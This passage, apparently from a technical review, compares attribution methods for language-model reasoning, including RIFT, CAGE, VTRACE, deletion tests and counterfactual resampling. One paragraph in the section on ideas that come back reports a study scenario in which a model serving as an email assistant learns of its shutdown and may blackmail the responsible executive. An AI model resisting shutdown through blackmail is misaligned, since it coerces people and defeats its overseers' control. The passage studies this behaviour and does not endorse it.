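Jin and colleagues compared the scores on 576 held-out prompts, using three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the prompts, 448 of them, were synthetic retrieval tasks with a single letter as the answer:

- In single-hop lookup, each record pairs a word with a letter, as in "river: M", and the model must give the letter for one of the words.
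- In two-hop lookup, one word leads to a second word, which leads to the letter.
- In first-value recall, each word appears twice with different letters, and the model must give the first.

The other 128 prompts came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each had a one-word answer that the model could copy from the paragraph, and Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

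For each prompt, they scored 12 tokens, some of which the answer depended on. They replaced each token with another of the same kind, for example swapping a letter in a record for one the prompt didn't use, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. In the synthetic tasks, this preference was the gap between the model's scores for the correct letter and for a letter that never appeared as a value. For SQuAD, it was the log-probability of the answer. They repeated each test with a different replacement and averaged the sizes of the two changes.

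They then used the Spearman correlation to check whether each method ranked the 12 tokens in the same order as these measured effects. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Jin and colleagues originally expected effective resistance to work, but in an exploratory phase with 192 prompts for each of two models, it failed and the single path did much better. Before measuring effects on new prompts, they fixed their code, sample sizes and criterion for success. RIFT had to beat rollout, flow and simple closeness to the answer in every dataset, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. They kept this criterion when they added Llama and SQuAD, and RIFT met it in all 27 comparisons across nine datasets. Because they chose RIFT before seeing the new results, its success is unlikely to come from picking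 the best of several methods afterwards.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Closeness | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First-value recall | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RIFT's average correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across the nine datasets. The effects of two different replacements for the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so even a very good method would fall well short of 1. When Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with the effect of a single replacement, its correlation was 77% to 96% as high as the correlation between the two replacements.

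Much of this success comes from finding the relevant record. In the synthetic tasks, a score that only marked each token as relevant or irrelevant would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the irrelevant tokens, whose effects were small and noisy, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. RIFT did better on SQuAD, where it beat a similar marker by about 0.07 and ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts. None of the three baselines did so in more than 13 of the 64 prompts for either model.

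RIFT differs from rollout in following only one path and in adding resistances instead of multiplying weights. Jin and colleagues also tested a score that changes only the first of these. It uses the same graph and products as rollout, but scores each token by the largest product along any single path instead of the sum over all paths. Judging from the differences they report, this score beat rollout by 0.18 to 0.44 in every dataset, while RIFT beat the single-path score by at most 0.10. Most of RIFT's advantage over rollout therefore comes from not adding up the paths.

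### Position and content

The table shows how closely each score followed token position in the exploratory data. Negative numbers in the middle column mean the score favoured earlier tokens. The first number in each pair is for the Qwen3-1.7B base model, and the second is for its instruction-tuned version.

| Score | Correlation with closeness to the answer | Correlation with replacement effects |
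|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.73 / −0.60 | 0.02 / 0.28 |
| Attention flow | −1.00 / −1.00 | −0.13 / 0.00 |
| Inverse effective resistance | −0.96 / −0.91 | −0.14 / −0.01 |
| Widest path | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| RIFT | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.59 / 0.62 |

In the held-out data, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where flow's correlation with closeness was between −0.67 and −0.55.

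The capacity limits explain the nearly perfect ordering. Everything that reaches the answer must enter it through an edge in the last layer, so the flow from a source can't exceed the total weight of those edges from the source's position onwards. In the instruction-tuned 1.7B model, the flow equalled this limit exactly. Moving the source one position earlier adds another edge to the total, so the score can only rise, whatever token is there.

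Effective resistance favoured early tokens even with better edge weights. When Jin and colleagues based the weights on how sensitive each token's state was to small changes in the states below it, the bias remained almost perfect, with correlations of −0.99 and −0.98. Replacing all these weights with the same constant barely changed the ranking. But RIFT worked with several kinds of edge weight. With weights that accounted for the size of the vectors attention transfers, its correlation was 0.51 to 0.62 on the synthetic tasks and 0.57 and 0.65 on SQuAD.

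Depth also mattered. After two layers, rollout favoured tokens close to the answer (correlation 0.59), but at full depth it favoured early ones (−0.66). Depth isn't the only cause, though. In a small four-layer model, the correlation between effective resistance and position was only −0.16 with the sensitivity-based weights but −0.89 with attention weights. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how widely each token spreads its weight, since extra paths matter only if they receive some of that weight.

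A model may really depend more on tokens in some positions, so a score that follows position could be accurate. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) treats residual connections in more detail and averages rollouts over a large body of text. These averages closely match token influence measured with gradients and by blanking tokens out.

The two findings are compatible. Averaging over many texts largely removes the effect of each word's meaning and leaves the effect of position. Jin and colleagues compared tokens within single prompts, where position predicted influence poorly (closeness correlated with the replacement effects at only −0.19 to 0.12 within each dataset). Rollout may therefore describe how a model generally treats different positions but fail to identify the important word in a particular prompt.

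### Correcting for position

Abnar and Zuidema suggested correcting rollout and flow for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) develops a correction for flow. It requires every source to have a score of $c$, whatever its position, when every edge has the same capacity $c$.

Their printed formula doesn't achieve this. For a source at position $m$, a predicted token at position $n$ and $N$ tokens in total, it divides the flow by

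$$1 + \bigl(N-(n-m)\bigr) - m = 1 + N - n.$$

The source's position cancels out, so every source has the same divisor and the ranking doesn't change. Jin and colleagues' result for equal weights implies that the divisor should be $n-m$, the number of positions from the source up to the predicting position.

Even the right divisor might not help much with real weights. In the instruction-tuned 1.7B model, it would turn flow into the average last-layer weight over all positions from the source to the answer, and the source would be only one of perhaps 100 positions. Dividing rollout by the number of paths could overcorrect, because most of the $3 \times 10^{27}$ paths from a distant token may contribute almost nothing. Jin and colleagues tested no corrected versions, so their results apply only to the standard ones.

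### How far the result applies to reasoning

RIFT's experiment uses short prompts that the model answers immediately with a single token, without a reasoning trace, and the best path from the token containing the answer is nearly always a single move. The experiment shows that adding up weak paths can hide a strong direct one. It doesn't test cases where the evidence has to pass through a long calculation, or where several lines of reasoning each carry part of it.

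The VTRACE results suggest that long paths can carry useful information. When Yuan and colleagues included longer paths, more of the credit for the answer went to the image. A bias towards early tokens could have caused this, since the image comes first in their prompts. However, longer paths also improved the ranking among image patches alone, which moving credit from text to image wouldn't affect. A preference for the earliest patches probably wouldn't explain that improvement, since the important part of a picture can be anywhere.

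CAGE and VTRACE also build their graphs using different rules from RIFT's for which tokens can have edges and how to scale the weights. These rules can strengthen or remove the effect of position.

### Equal weights in CAGE and VTRACE

The calculations below are original working and do not come from any of these papers. They begin with a token graph in which every token has an edge of weight $w$ to every later one. As in the earlier example of how $\gamma$ affects long traces, but with $\gamma = 1$, the path sum at distance $d$ is

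$$w(1+w)^{d-1}.$$

With $w = 0.01$, summing all paths gives the token just before the answer a score of 0.01, a token 100 positions back 0.027, and a token 1,000 positions back about 208. The largest product along a single path is 0.01 for all three, because the direct edge is always the strongest path.

VTRACE divides the table by its largest entry, which turns every weight into 1 in this example. The path sum then equals the number of paths, $2^{d-1}$. But VTRACE's final score multiplies a token's influence on the target by 1 plus the influence it receives. For a token at position $r$ and a target at position $t$, the two factors are

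$$1+\text{In}(r) = (1+w)^{r-1}, \qquad \text{Out}(r) = w(1+w)^{t-r-1}.$$

Their product is

$$(1+w)^{r-1}\,w(1+w)^{t-r-1} = w(1+w)^{t-2}.$$

The score does not depend on the position $r$, so it is the same for every token. An early token has more paths to the answer than a late one, but fewer paths leading into it. When all the weights are equal, these two effects cancel exactly, whatever the value of $w$.

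CAGE also gives each of the $P$ prompt tokens the same score, $1/P$, in this case. Its edges lead only into generated tokens, so every prompt token has the same set of onward paths. The random walk back from the answer is therefore equally likely to stop at any prompt token.

The rule about edges, not the row scaling, removes the bias here. If CAGE kept its scaling but allowed edges between prompt tokens, the token at position $i$ would score $1/i$, so the first token would score 1 and the hundredth 0.01.

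The formula still applies to reasoning tokens in CAGE. With four prompt tokens and three reasoning tokens before the answer, each prompt token scores 0.25, while the reasoning tokens score 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14. The path sum therefore tends to favour earlier steps when it is used to find the most important reasoning step.

### Weights that fade with distance

Equal weights are unrealistic, because direct influence usually falls with distance. Suppose neighbouring tokens have an edge of weight $w$, and each extra position between two tokens multiplies the weight by $\rho$, a number below 1. The path sum becomes

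$$w(w+\rho)^{d-1}.$$

Moving the source back one position weakens its existing edges by a factor of $\rho$, but also adds paths through the position it just left, which contribute a factor of $w$. The path sum favours early tokens if $w+\rho$ is greater than 1 and late tokens if it is less than 1.

In VTRACE, this balance can depend on a single unusual pair of tokens, because the largest entry in the table sets the scale for all the others. The next table compares the prompt tokens at positions 1 and 101, with $\rho = 0.9$. Each number is the early token's score divided by the late token's, so 1 means no preference. The calculation excludes paths through the unusual pair.

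| Largest entry in the table | Largest product | Path sum | VTRACE's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as the edge between neighbours | 1 | $7.5 \times 10^{27}$ | 0.90 |
| 5 times as large | 0.00003 | 14,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 times as large | 0.00003 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 20 times as large | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

VTRACE's final score avoids the extreme preference for early tokens in the first two rows, but it favours the later token in every row, by a factor of 11 even in the third row, where the path sum is neutral. The largest product along one path also strongly favours the later token in most rows, so a score based on a single path can still depend on token position.

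CAGE would give a ratio of 0.00003 in every row. The paths from the two prompt tokens differ only in their first edge, which is weaker for the more distant token. This is an error only if the model's use of the prompt falls less with distance than the edge weights do.

Real edge weights are more irregular than this, so the size and direction of the bias have to be measured. One test is to replace each edge's weight with the average for edges of the same distance and recompute the scores. If the ranking barely changed, the method would mostly be measuring position. Another is to move the same fact to different places in the prompt and check whether its score rose and fell with the effect of replacing it. Neither Walker and Ewetz nor Yuan and colleagues report such tests.

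## Testing the ranking by removing and restoring prompt tokens

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct-only attribution by removing high-scoring parts of the prompt and measuring how much less likely the response became. Yuan and colleagues used the same approach to compare VTRACE with seven other methods. Both found that summing paths improved the rankings. How well these tests measure influence through the reasoning depends on what the researchers kept fixed and which tokens' probabilities they measured.

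### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, introduced the two standard tests. Adapted to a language model, a deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the model once and keep its response.
2. Rank the prompt tokens by attribution score.
3. Replace the highest-ranked tokens with something uninformative, and measure the probability of the original response.
4. Replace the next group as well, and continue until none of the original tokens are left.

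In a deletion test, a good ranking makes the probability of the response fall early. An insertion test starts from the fully replaced prompt and restores the tokens, highest-ranked first, so the probability should rise early. Deletion shows whether the response stays likely without the top tokens, and insertion shows whether those tokens alone are enough to make it likely. The results can differ if, for example, a prompt states a fact twice. Removing one copy may barely lower the probability, while restoring one copy may be enough to raise it.

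Walker and Ewetz ran only deletion tests, in which they replaced whole prompt sentences, one at a time, with end-of-sequence tokens. Yuan and colleagues ran both deletion and restoration tests on image patches and question tokens. They blurred the selected parts of the image and passed it through the model again, and they replaced question tokens with padding. To save time, they divided the ranking into 20 groups, so each step changed about 5% of the tokens. In the earlier example of the officer's cap, where the image has 176 patches, the cap would be blurred at the first step if it ranked 2nd, at the sixth if it ranked 51st, and at the nineteenth if it ranked 164th.

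### RISE and MAS

Suppose the café prompt has four sentences, which give the purchase of 7 crates of 12 bottles, the return of 9 bottles, the question, and the café's opening hours. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentences removed | Probability of the response | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| purchase | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| purchase, return | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| purchase, return, question | 0.22 | 0.04 |
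| all four | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The last column rescales the probabilities to run from 1 to 0. If $f_k$ is the probability after step $k$ and $K$ is the last step, the rescaled value is

$$r_k = \frac{f_k - f_K}{f_0 - f_K}.$$

Yuan and colleagues also replace each value with the lowest one so far, so that the curve never rises. The RISE score is the area under this curve. (RISE was originally the name of the 2018 paper's own attribution method.) With four equal steps, the area is

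$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12(1.00) + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.04 + \tfrac12(0)\right) = 0.235.$$

Another method might rank the return above the purchase. If removing the return alone leaves a probability of 0.65, the second value on the curve becomes 0.90 and the RISE score rises to 0.385, which is worse. The rest of the curve doesn't change, because both methods have removed the same two sentences by the second step.

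RISE depends only on the order of the tokens. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that such tests ignore the sizes of the scores, and they propose magnitude aligned scoring, or MAS, to take these into account. Let $m_k$ be the share of the total attribution that belongs to tokens still in place after step $k$. In the version that Yuan and colleagues use, deletion MAS is the area under

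$$r_k + |r_k - m_k|.$$

The added term is zero when the remaining attribution matches the remaining response. For insertion, where higher scores are better, MAS subtracts the mismatch instead.

Neither score measures how much the response depended on the prompt, because rescaling makes every curve run between 1 and 0, whether the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.20 or only to 0.69. Dividing by a very small fall can also magnify noise. *FRInGe* (2026), which uses MAS to test image attributions, leaves out images for which the model is no more confident with the original than with a blurred version. Yuan and colleagues describe no such filter.

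### Attribution coverage

Walker and Ewetz also tested whether CAGE credits the sentences that a person would need to solve a problem. If $G$ is the set of relevant sentences and $q_j$ is the share of all prompt credit that sentence $j$ receives, attribution coverage is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G}\mathbf{1}\left(\frac{1}{2|G|} \le q_j \le \frac{3}{2|G|}\right).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. In the café prompt, the three relevant sentences are the purchase, the return and the question. Each counts as covered if it receives between one sixth and one half of the credit.

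Here are two invented attributions that rank the sentences in the same order:

| Attribution | Purchase | Return | Question | Hours | RISE | MAS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concentrated | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.33 |
| even | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

RISE can't distinguish the two attributions. MAS favours the concentrated one because the model relied mainly on the purchase. Coverage favours the even one because it compares the scores with an equal split among the sentences a person considers relevant, not with the model's behaviour. If the model depends on one sentence much more than the others, an accurate attribution will therefore have poor coverage.

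### CAGE's results

Walker and Ewetz tested their five measures of direct influence with the 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3 and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen 3, on three datasets:

- Each Facts prompt contains nine statements from Wikipedia and asks for a list of three. The attribution explains two of the three listed facts. Walker and Ewetz sampled the facts in the response themselves, so the test concerns what makes a given list probable, not how the model would choose one.
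- Math combines arithmetic word problems from two existing collections, with the text "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The model answers freely, and the attribution explains its final sentence.
- MorehopQA requires the model to find facts in a long passage and reason from them. One question asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

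CAGE scored better than direct-only attribution in all 120 deletion comparisons, which covered five measures, four models, three datasets and both RISE and MAS. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. The 120 comparisons are far from independent, since RISE and MAS use the same deletion curves and the five measures are applied to the same kinds of examples. Some differences are also tiny. For example, with context length probing on Facts, CAGE only lowered RISE for Qwen 3 8B from 0.185 to 0.184.

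The next table shows the average of the published scores for each measure. The RISE average includes all four models and all three datasets, and lower is better. The coverage average includes the four models on Math only, and higher is better.

| Measure | RISE, direct-only | RISE, CAGE | Coverage, direct-only | Coverage, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.230 | 0.431 |
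| ReAGent | 0.256 | 0.208 | 0.252 | 0.451 |
| Context length probing | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.411 | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.283 | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Attention × gradients | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.356 | 0.388 |

Summing paths lowers RISE by 17% with sentence removal and 18% with ReAGent, but by only 5% to 8% with the other three measures. So CAGE's benefit depends heavily on which scores it starts from.

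The same is true of the 40% average gain in the paper's abstract, which refers to coverage on Math, not the deletion tests. CAGE won 17 of the 20 coverage comparisons, and its three losses were small. But the gain averages about 87% for sentence removal and ReAGent, whose coverage was already low, and about 9% for the other three measures. Even with CAGE, fewer than half of the relevant sentences usually receive a share within the required range. The inserted text is also very easy to ignore, since it contains no numbers and includes a statement that it is unrelated. An irrelevant sentence with a number in it, such as one about 15 boxes of biscuits, would be a harder test.

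### Which tokens CAGE's test measures

Walker and Ewetz call the quantity they measure both the "output probability" and the "generation probability". They define an output as the part of the response to be explained, such as the final sentence of a Math answer. The test might therefore measure the probability of only that sentence or of the whole response, and these would support different conclusions. They also don't state that the earlier reasoning stays in place during the test, although measuring the probability of an existing sentence normally requires this.

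If the test measures only the final sentence, direct-only attribution with sentence removal computes its scores the same way the test does. It therefore removes the best possible sentence first, as long as its largest score is positive. CAGE could do better only at later steps, for example by identifying two sentences that matter mainly in combination. It would be surprising if that alone improved RISE by 17%.

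CAGE's advantage is easier to understand if the test measures the whole response. Direct-only attribution explains just the final sentence, but it would then also score worse for missing prompt sentences that affected earlier parts of the response. In Walker and Ewetz's example from Facts, CAGE credits a fact that the response lists before the two target sentences. Removing that fact from the prompt would make the whole response much less likely, even if it hardly affected the target sentences. CAGE would score better for crediting it whether or not any influence passed from one listed fact to the next.

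The size of the gains therefore suggests that the test measures the whole response, though the paper doesn't settle this. If it does, a fairer baseline would add up the direct influence of each prompt sentence on every generated sentence. If CAGE still scored higher than that baseline, the advantage would come from the paths between generated sentences.

### VTRACE's results

Yuan and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using the complete response as both the attribution target and the text whose probability they measured. Their six benchmarks cover general visual questions, mathematics with diagrams, university exam questions and visual puzzles. For each question, the model generated one response of up to 2,048 tokens, and the researchers applied every attribution method to that response.

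The table shows the published RISE scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the six benchmarks. "Image" means only image patches change, and "joint" means patches and question tokens share one ranking. HETA is a gradient method that also accounts for interactions between input tokens.

| Method | Image insertion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
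| HETA | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| Information flow routes | 0.577 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE had the best RISE score on every benchmark. On average, it improved on each benchmark's strongest baseline by 7.1% for joint insertion and 18.0% for joint deletion. For image patches alone, the improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%. VTRACE also led on both correct and incorrect answers, which matters because an attribution method should identify the evidence that misled a model as well as the evidence that helped it.

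FlashTrace, which follows a limited number of steps through the reasoning, was the strongest baseline in the joint tests. But FlowTracer, which follows every path that reaches the answer, did worse than information flow routes, which don't trace influence through earlier generated tokens. This suggests that following all paths isn't enough to produce a good ranking. FlowTracer's weaker result could be due to its attention-based edges or its focus on reasoning tokens rather than the prompt.

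VTRACE's lead was less complete on other models. It won all the comparisons on Qwen3-VL-4B, but a baseline beat it in 5 of 48 comparisons on the InternVL3.5 models:

| Model | Benchmark and test | VTRACE | Better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | MMStar, joint insertion, RISE | 0.707 | HETA, 0.714 |
| 8B | MMStar, joint deletion, RISE | 0.103 | FlashTrace, 0.101 |
| 8B | MathVerse, image deletion, MAS | 0.251 | FlowTracer, 0.248 |
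| 8B | VisualPuzzles, image insertion, RISE | 0.617 | Attention rollout, 0.622 |
| 8B | VisualPuzzles, image insertion, MAS | 0.487 | Attention rollout, 0.508 |

VTRACE trails by a small margin in most of these cases. Yuan and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between questions, so it is unclear whether such small gaps are meaningful. Still, these results contradict their statement that VTRACE had the highest insertion scores on InternVL3.5-8B across benchmarks.

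### What the ablation isolates

The comparison with other methods can't show why VTRACE did better, since it differs from them in several ways. Yuan and colleagues therefore removed one component at a time and measured RISE again:

| Version | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| without subtracting the mean | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
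| without multi-step paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| without balancing image and text | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Removing the multi-step paths worsens the ranking the most by far. This is better evidence for path summing than CAGE's results, because the version without those paths still counts direct influence on every token of the response. The paths therefore improve the ranking even when evidence for early reasoning already gets credit for its direct influence.

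The drop in joint insertion from 0.610 to 0.470 when paths are removed probably overstates how much they help in general. Without paths, VTRACE scores well below the average of 0.536 for information flow routes, so its direct scores seem unusually poor at ranking patches and words together. On image patches alone, its direct scores do about as well as information flow routes (0.578 against 0.577), and adding paths raises the result to 0.631. This gain of about 0.05 is a more cautious estimate of what paths contribute. The ablation's averages for the full method differ slightly from those in the main results, so small gaps between the two experiments mean little.

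The ablation doesn't show that the useful paths pass through the reasoning, either. Removing multi-step paths also removes those from image patches through question words, which VTRACE allows and CAGE doesn't. Summing those paths could improve the ranking even if no important influence passed from one reasoning token to another. Comparing VTRACE with a version that kept only paths through generated tokens would distinguish the two explanations.

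Balancing image and text scores matters much less, but it raises a different concern. To set the balance, VTRACE measures how far the log-probability of the response falls when it masks the image ($D_I$), the text ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). The image's contribution is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right),$$

and the text's contribution swaps the roles of $I$ and $T$. If the three falls are 2, 3 and 6, the image contributes 2.5 and the text 3.5, so the image gets 42% of the total credit. This measures nearly the same thing as the joint deletion test, and the baselines don't get the benefit of it.

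*Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) goes much further in this direction. It uses the test metrics themselves to generate attributions, so a method can score well without tracing how information moves through a model. Balancing appears to give VTRACE only a small advantage. Without it, joint insertion is still 0.602, compared with an average of 0.573 for FlashTrace.

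Yuan and colleagues also used VTRACE in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. They gave extra weight to the 40% of response tokens with the highest attribution scores. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 65.27, compared with 63.99 for ordinary reinforcement learning, although accuracy fell slightly on two of the benchmarks. The researchers didn't test the same weighting on tokens chosen by direct influence alone or at random. The result suggests that VTRACE's scores can be useful in training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of summing paths.

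### The effect of freezing the trace

VTRACE's tests use a frozen trace. If the response is $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ and $X$ is the altered prompt, the measured quantity is

$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

Each token of the response follows the original reasoning, so removing a prompt token can't affect the answer by changing the wording of that reasoning. Removing "12" from the café prompt still lowers $f$, mainly because it makes the "12" in the written "7 × 12" less likely. This is direct influence on an early token, so a method can do well here without finding any path from that token to the answer. Indirect influence can still pass through the model's internal states, which suits VTRACE's edges better than CAGE's.

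Averaging over tokens can also hide a patch's effect on the answer. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, and removing an image patch lowers the probability of the final answer token from 0.9 to 0.3 but affects nothing else. The log-probability of that token falls by 1.1, but the average falls by less than 0.004, so $f$ drops by only about 0.4%. Removing a patch that decides the answer could therefore lower $f$ less than removing one that slightly affects a long description of the picture. One plot in the paper shows how the answer's probability recovers as prompt tokens are restored, but the benchmark scores all use the whole response.

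A frozen trace is appropriate for some questions, such as what made the steps of one particular trace likely. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* studies this under the name local causality. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one unit of the prompt or reasoning at a time and measures the effect on all later units in a single forward pass. This takes far less compute than generating new reasoning. But finding out whether a different prompt would have led to a different answer requires the model to write its reasoning again.

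### Unfamiliar inputs

As with sentence removal, part of the drop in probability in a deletion test may come from the strangeness of the altered input. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) calls this out-of-domain problem a fundamental limitation of such tests. The tests use the same kinds of replacement for every method, but the altered inputs still differ because the order of removal depends on the ranking.

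*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion when testing image classifiers, because the early steps of deletion stay close to the real input, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. It also finds that sharply focused attributions tend to do well on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion. VTRACE leads on both tests, so its lead is less likely to come merely from how widely it spreads its scores. CAGE has only deletion results, so the same check isn't available for it.

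More natural replacements would reduce the problem. Jin and colleagues swapped each token for another of the same kind when they tested RIFT, and AttriCoT deletes a unit's tokens instead of replacing them with filler. Deletion can still leave a question without the facts it refers to, but the remaining text is ordinary language.

### The missing comparison with a strongest path

None of these benchmark results compare the sum of all paths through the reasoning with the strongest path, and no benchmark-wide comparison seems to exist elsewhere. Walker and Ewetz compare CAGE only with direct-only attribution. Yuan and colleagues compare VTRACE with the highest-attribution path in just one example, the officer's cap, and their other comparisons vary the number of steps. Jin and colleagues compare single paths with sums of paths on hundreds of prompts, but their paths run through the layers of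 a model that answers in one token.

CAGE and VTRACE therefore provide evidence that adding indirect influence improves rankings on these tests, but not that every path is necessary, since one strong path might account for most of the improvement. Testing this with VTRACE's edge weights would take little computation, because finding the strongest paths takes no more than summing all of them.

The experiment would need a careful definition of the strongest path when the target is a whole response. Keeping only the best path from each patch to any response token would strictly test RIFT's idea. Adding up the scores of the best paths to each of 300 response tokens would combine 300 paths, so a good result would be weaker evidence that a single path is enough.

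## Testing indirect influence by changing the reasoning

Tests that keep the reasoning trace fixed don't measure influence that passes through the text the model writes. Measuring that influence requires changing part of the prompt or the reasoning, letting the model rewrite everything after that point, and comparing the new answer with the original.

Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers. The test therefore needs many runs with the original text and many with the altered text. Its result is the difference between the two distributions of answers.

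### Resampling from each sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the sentences of a reasoning trace. They gave DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

To test a sentence $S_i$, they kept everything before it and generated 100 continuations, each of which began with a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They compared these with 100 continuations that kept $S_i$. The model often wrote much the same sentence again, so they counted only continuations in which $T_i$ differed in meaning from $S_i$. Their criterion was a similarity below 0.8 between the two sentences' embeddings, here lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. The counterfactual importance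 of $S_i$ is then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right],$$

where $A'$ is the final answer after a replacement, $A$ is the final answer when $S_i$ stays, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An older measure, forced-answer importance, interrupts the model before and after a sentence and makes it answer immediately. This misses early steps whose consequences the model hasn't worked out yet. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20 until sentence 13 started a conversion through decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. The share of correct continuations rose sharply at sentence 13, but forced answers didn't show the change.

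The two measures also ranked sentence types differently. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, while plans and expressions of doubt had the highest counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though they tested it on the same ten problems.

A path sum can reasonably differ from counterfactual importance. The answer to the café problem passes through "84", so a path sum gives that step a lot of credit. But if the model would almost always reach 84 some other way, replacing the sentence barely changes the answer.

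### The influence of one sentence on another

Bogdan and colleagues used the same continuations to measure how one sentence affects a later one:

$$P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(S_j \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced by } T_i \not\approx S_i).$$

A later sentence $S_j$ counts as appearing if some sentence in the continuation has a similarity of at least 0.8 to it. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability that "Starting with the 4's" would appear by 0.39. Adding up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22. CAGE and VTRACE set negative weights to zero, so they could not represent this second effect.

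The published pseudocode for this measure leaves out the condition that $T_i$ differs from $S_i$. This omission can change the scores a great deal. Suppose $S_j$ appears 80% of the time after $S_i$ and 20% of the time after a different sentence, and the model produces $S_i$ again in half of the replacements. The formula gives an importance of 0.60, but the pseudocode gives 0.30.

### Ideas that come back

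A model may also drop an idea at one point and state it a few sentences later. The test then shows little effect, even if the answer depends on the idea. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea does not reappear anywhere in the trace, and measures importance only on those traces.

They tested this in a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. They used four models, 20 traces per model and 100 continuations per sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence. With the stricter measure, planning sentences stood out, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). A weakness of the stricter measure is that traces in which an idea never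 returns may differ in other ways. For example, the model may already have been heading for another decision.

The measured effect also depends on whether a person or the model writes the new sentence. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions had effects near zero, while sentences the model had generated at that point reduced blackmail by up to 100%. Replacing "84" with "70" by hand might therefore understate the influence of "84", because the model could notice the error and correct it. Changing "12" to "10" in the prompt avoids this problem because the model then writes the new reasoning itself.

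*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) raises the concern that continuing from a promising point in a trace may work well only because the model has already spent tokens on the problem. The paper compared such continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total budget. Only 1 of 178 comparisons showed value that fresh computation couldn't reproduce. This is evidence against calling particular steps uniquely valuable, but it doesn't show that they had no influence, since a sentence can decide the answer in one trace even if another attempt would reach the same answer differently.

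### Separating the effect that passes through the reasoning

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that goes around it. Here, the intermediate variable is the text of the reasoning. The analysis combines each version of the prompt with the reasoning written for each version. These invented probabilities of a hinted answer show how it works:

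| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

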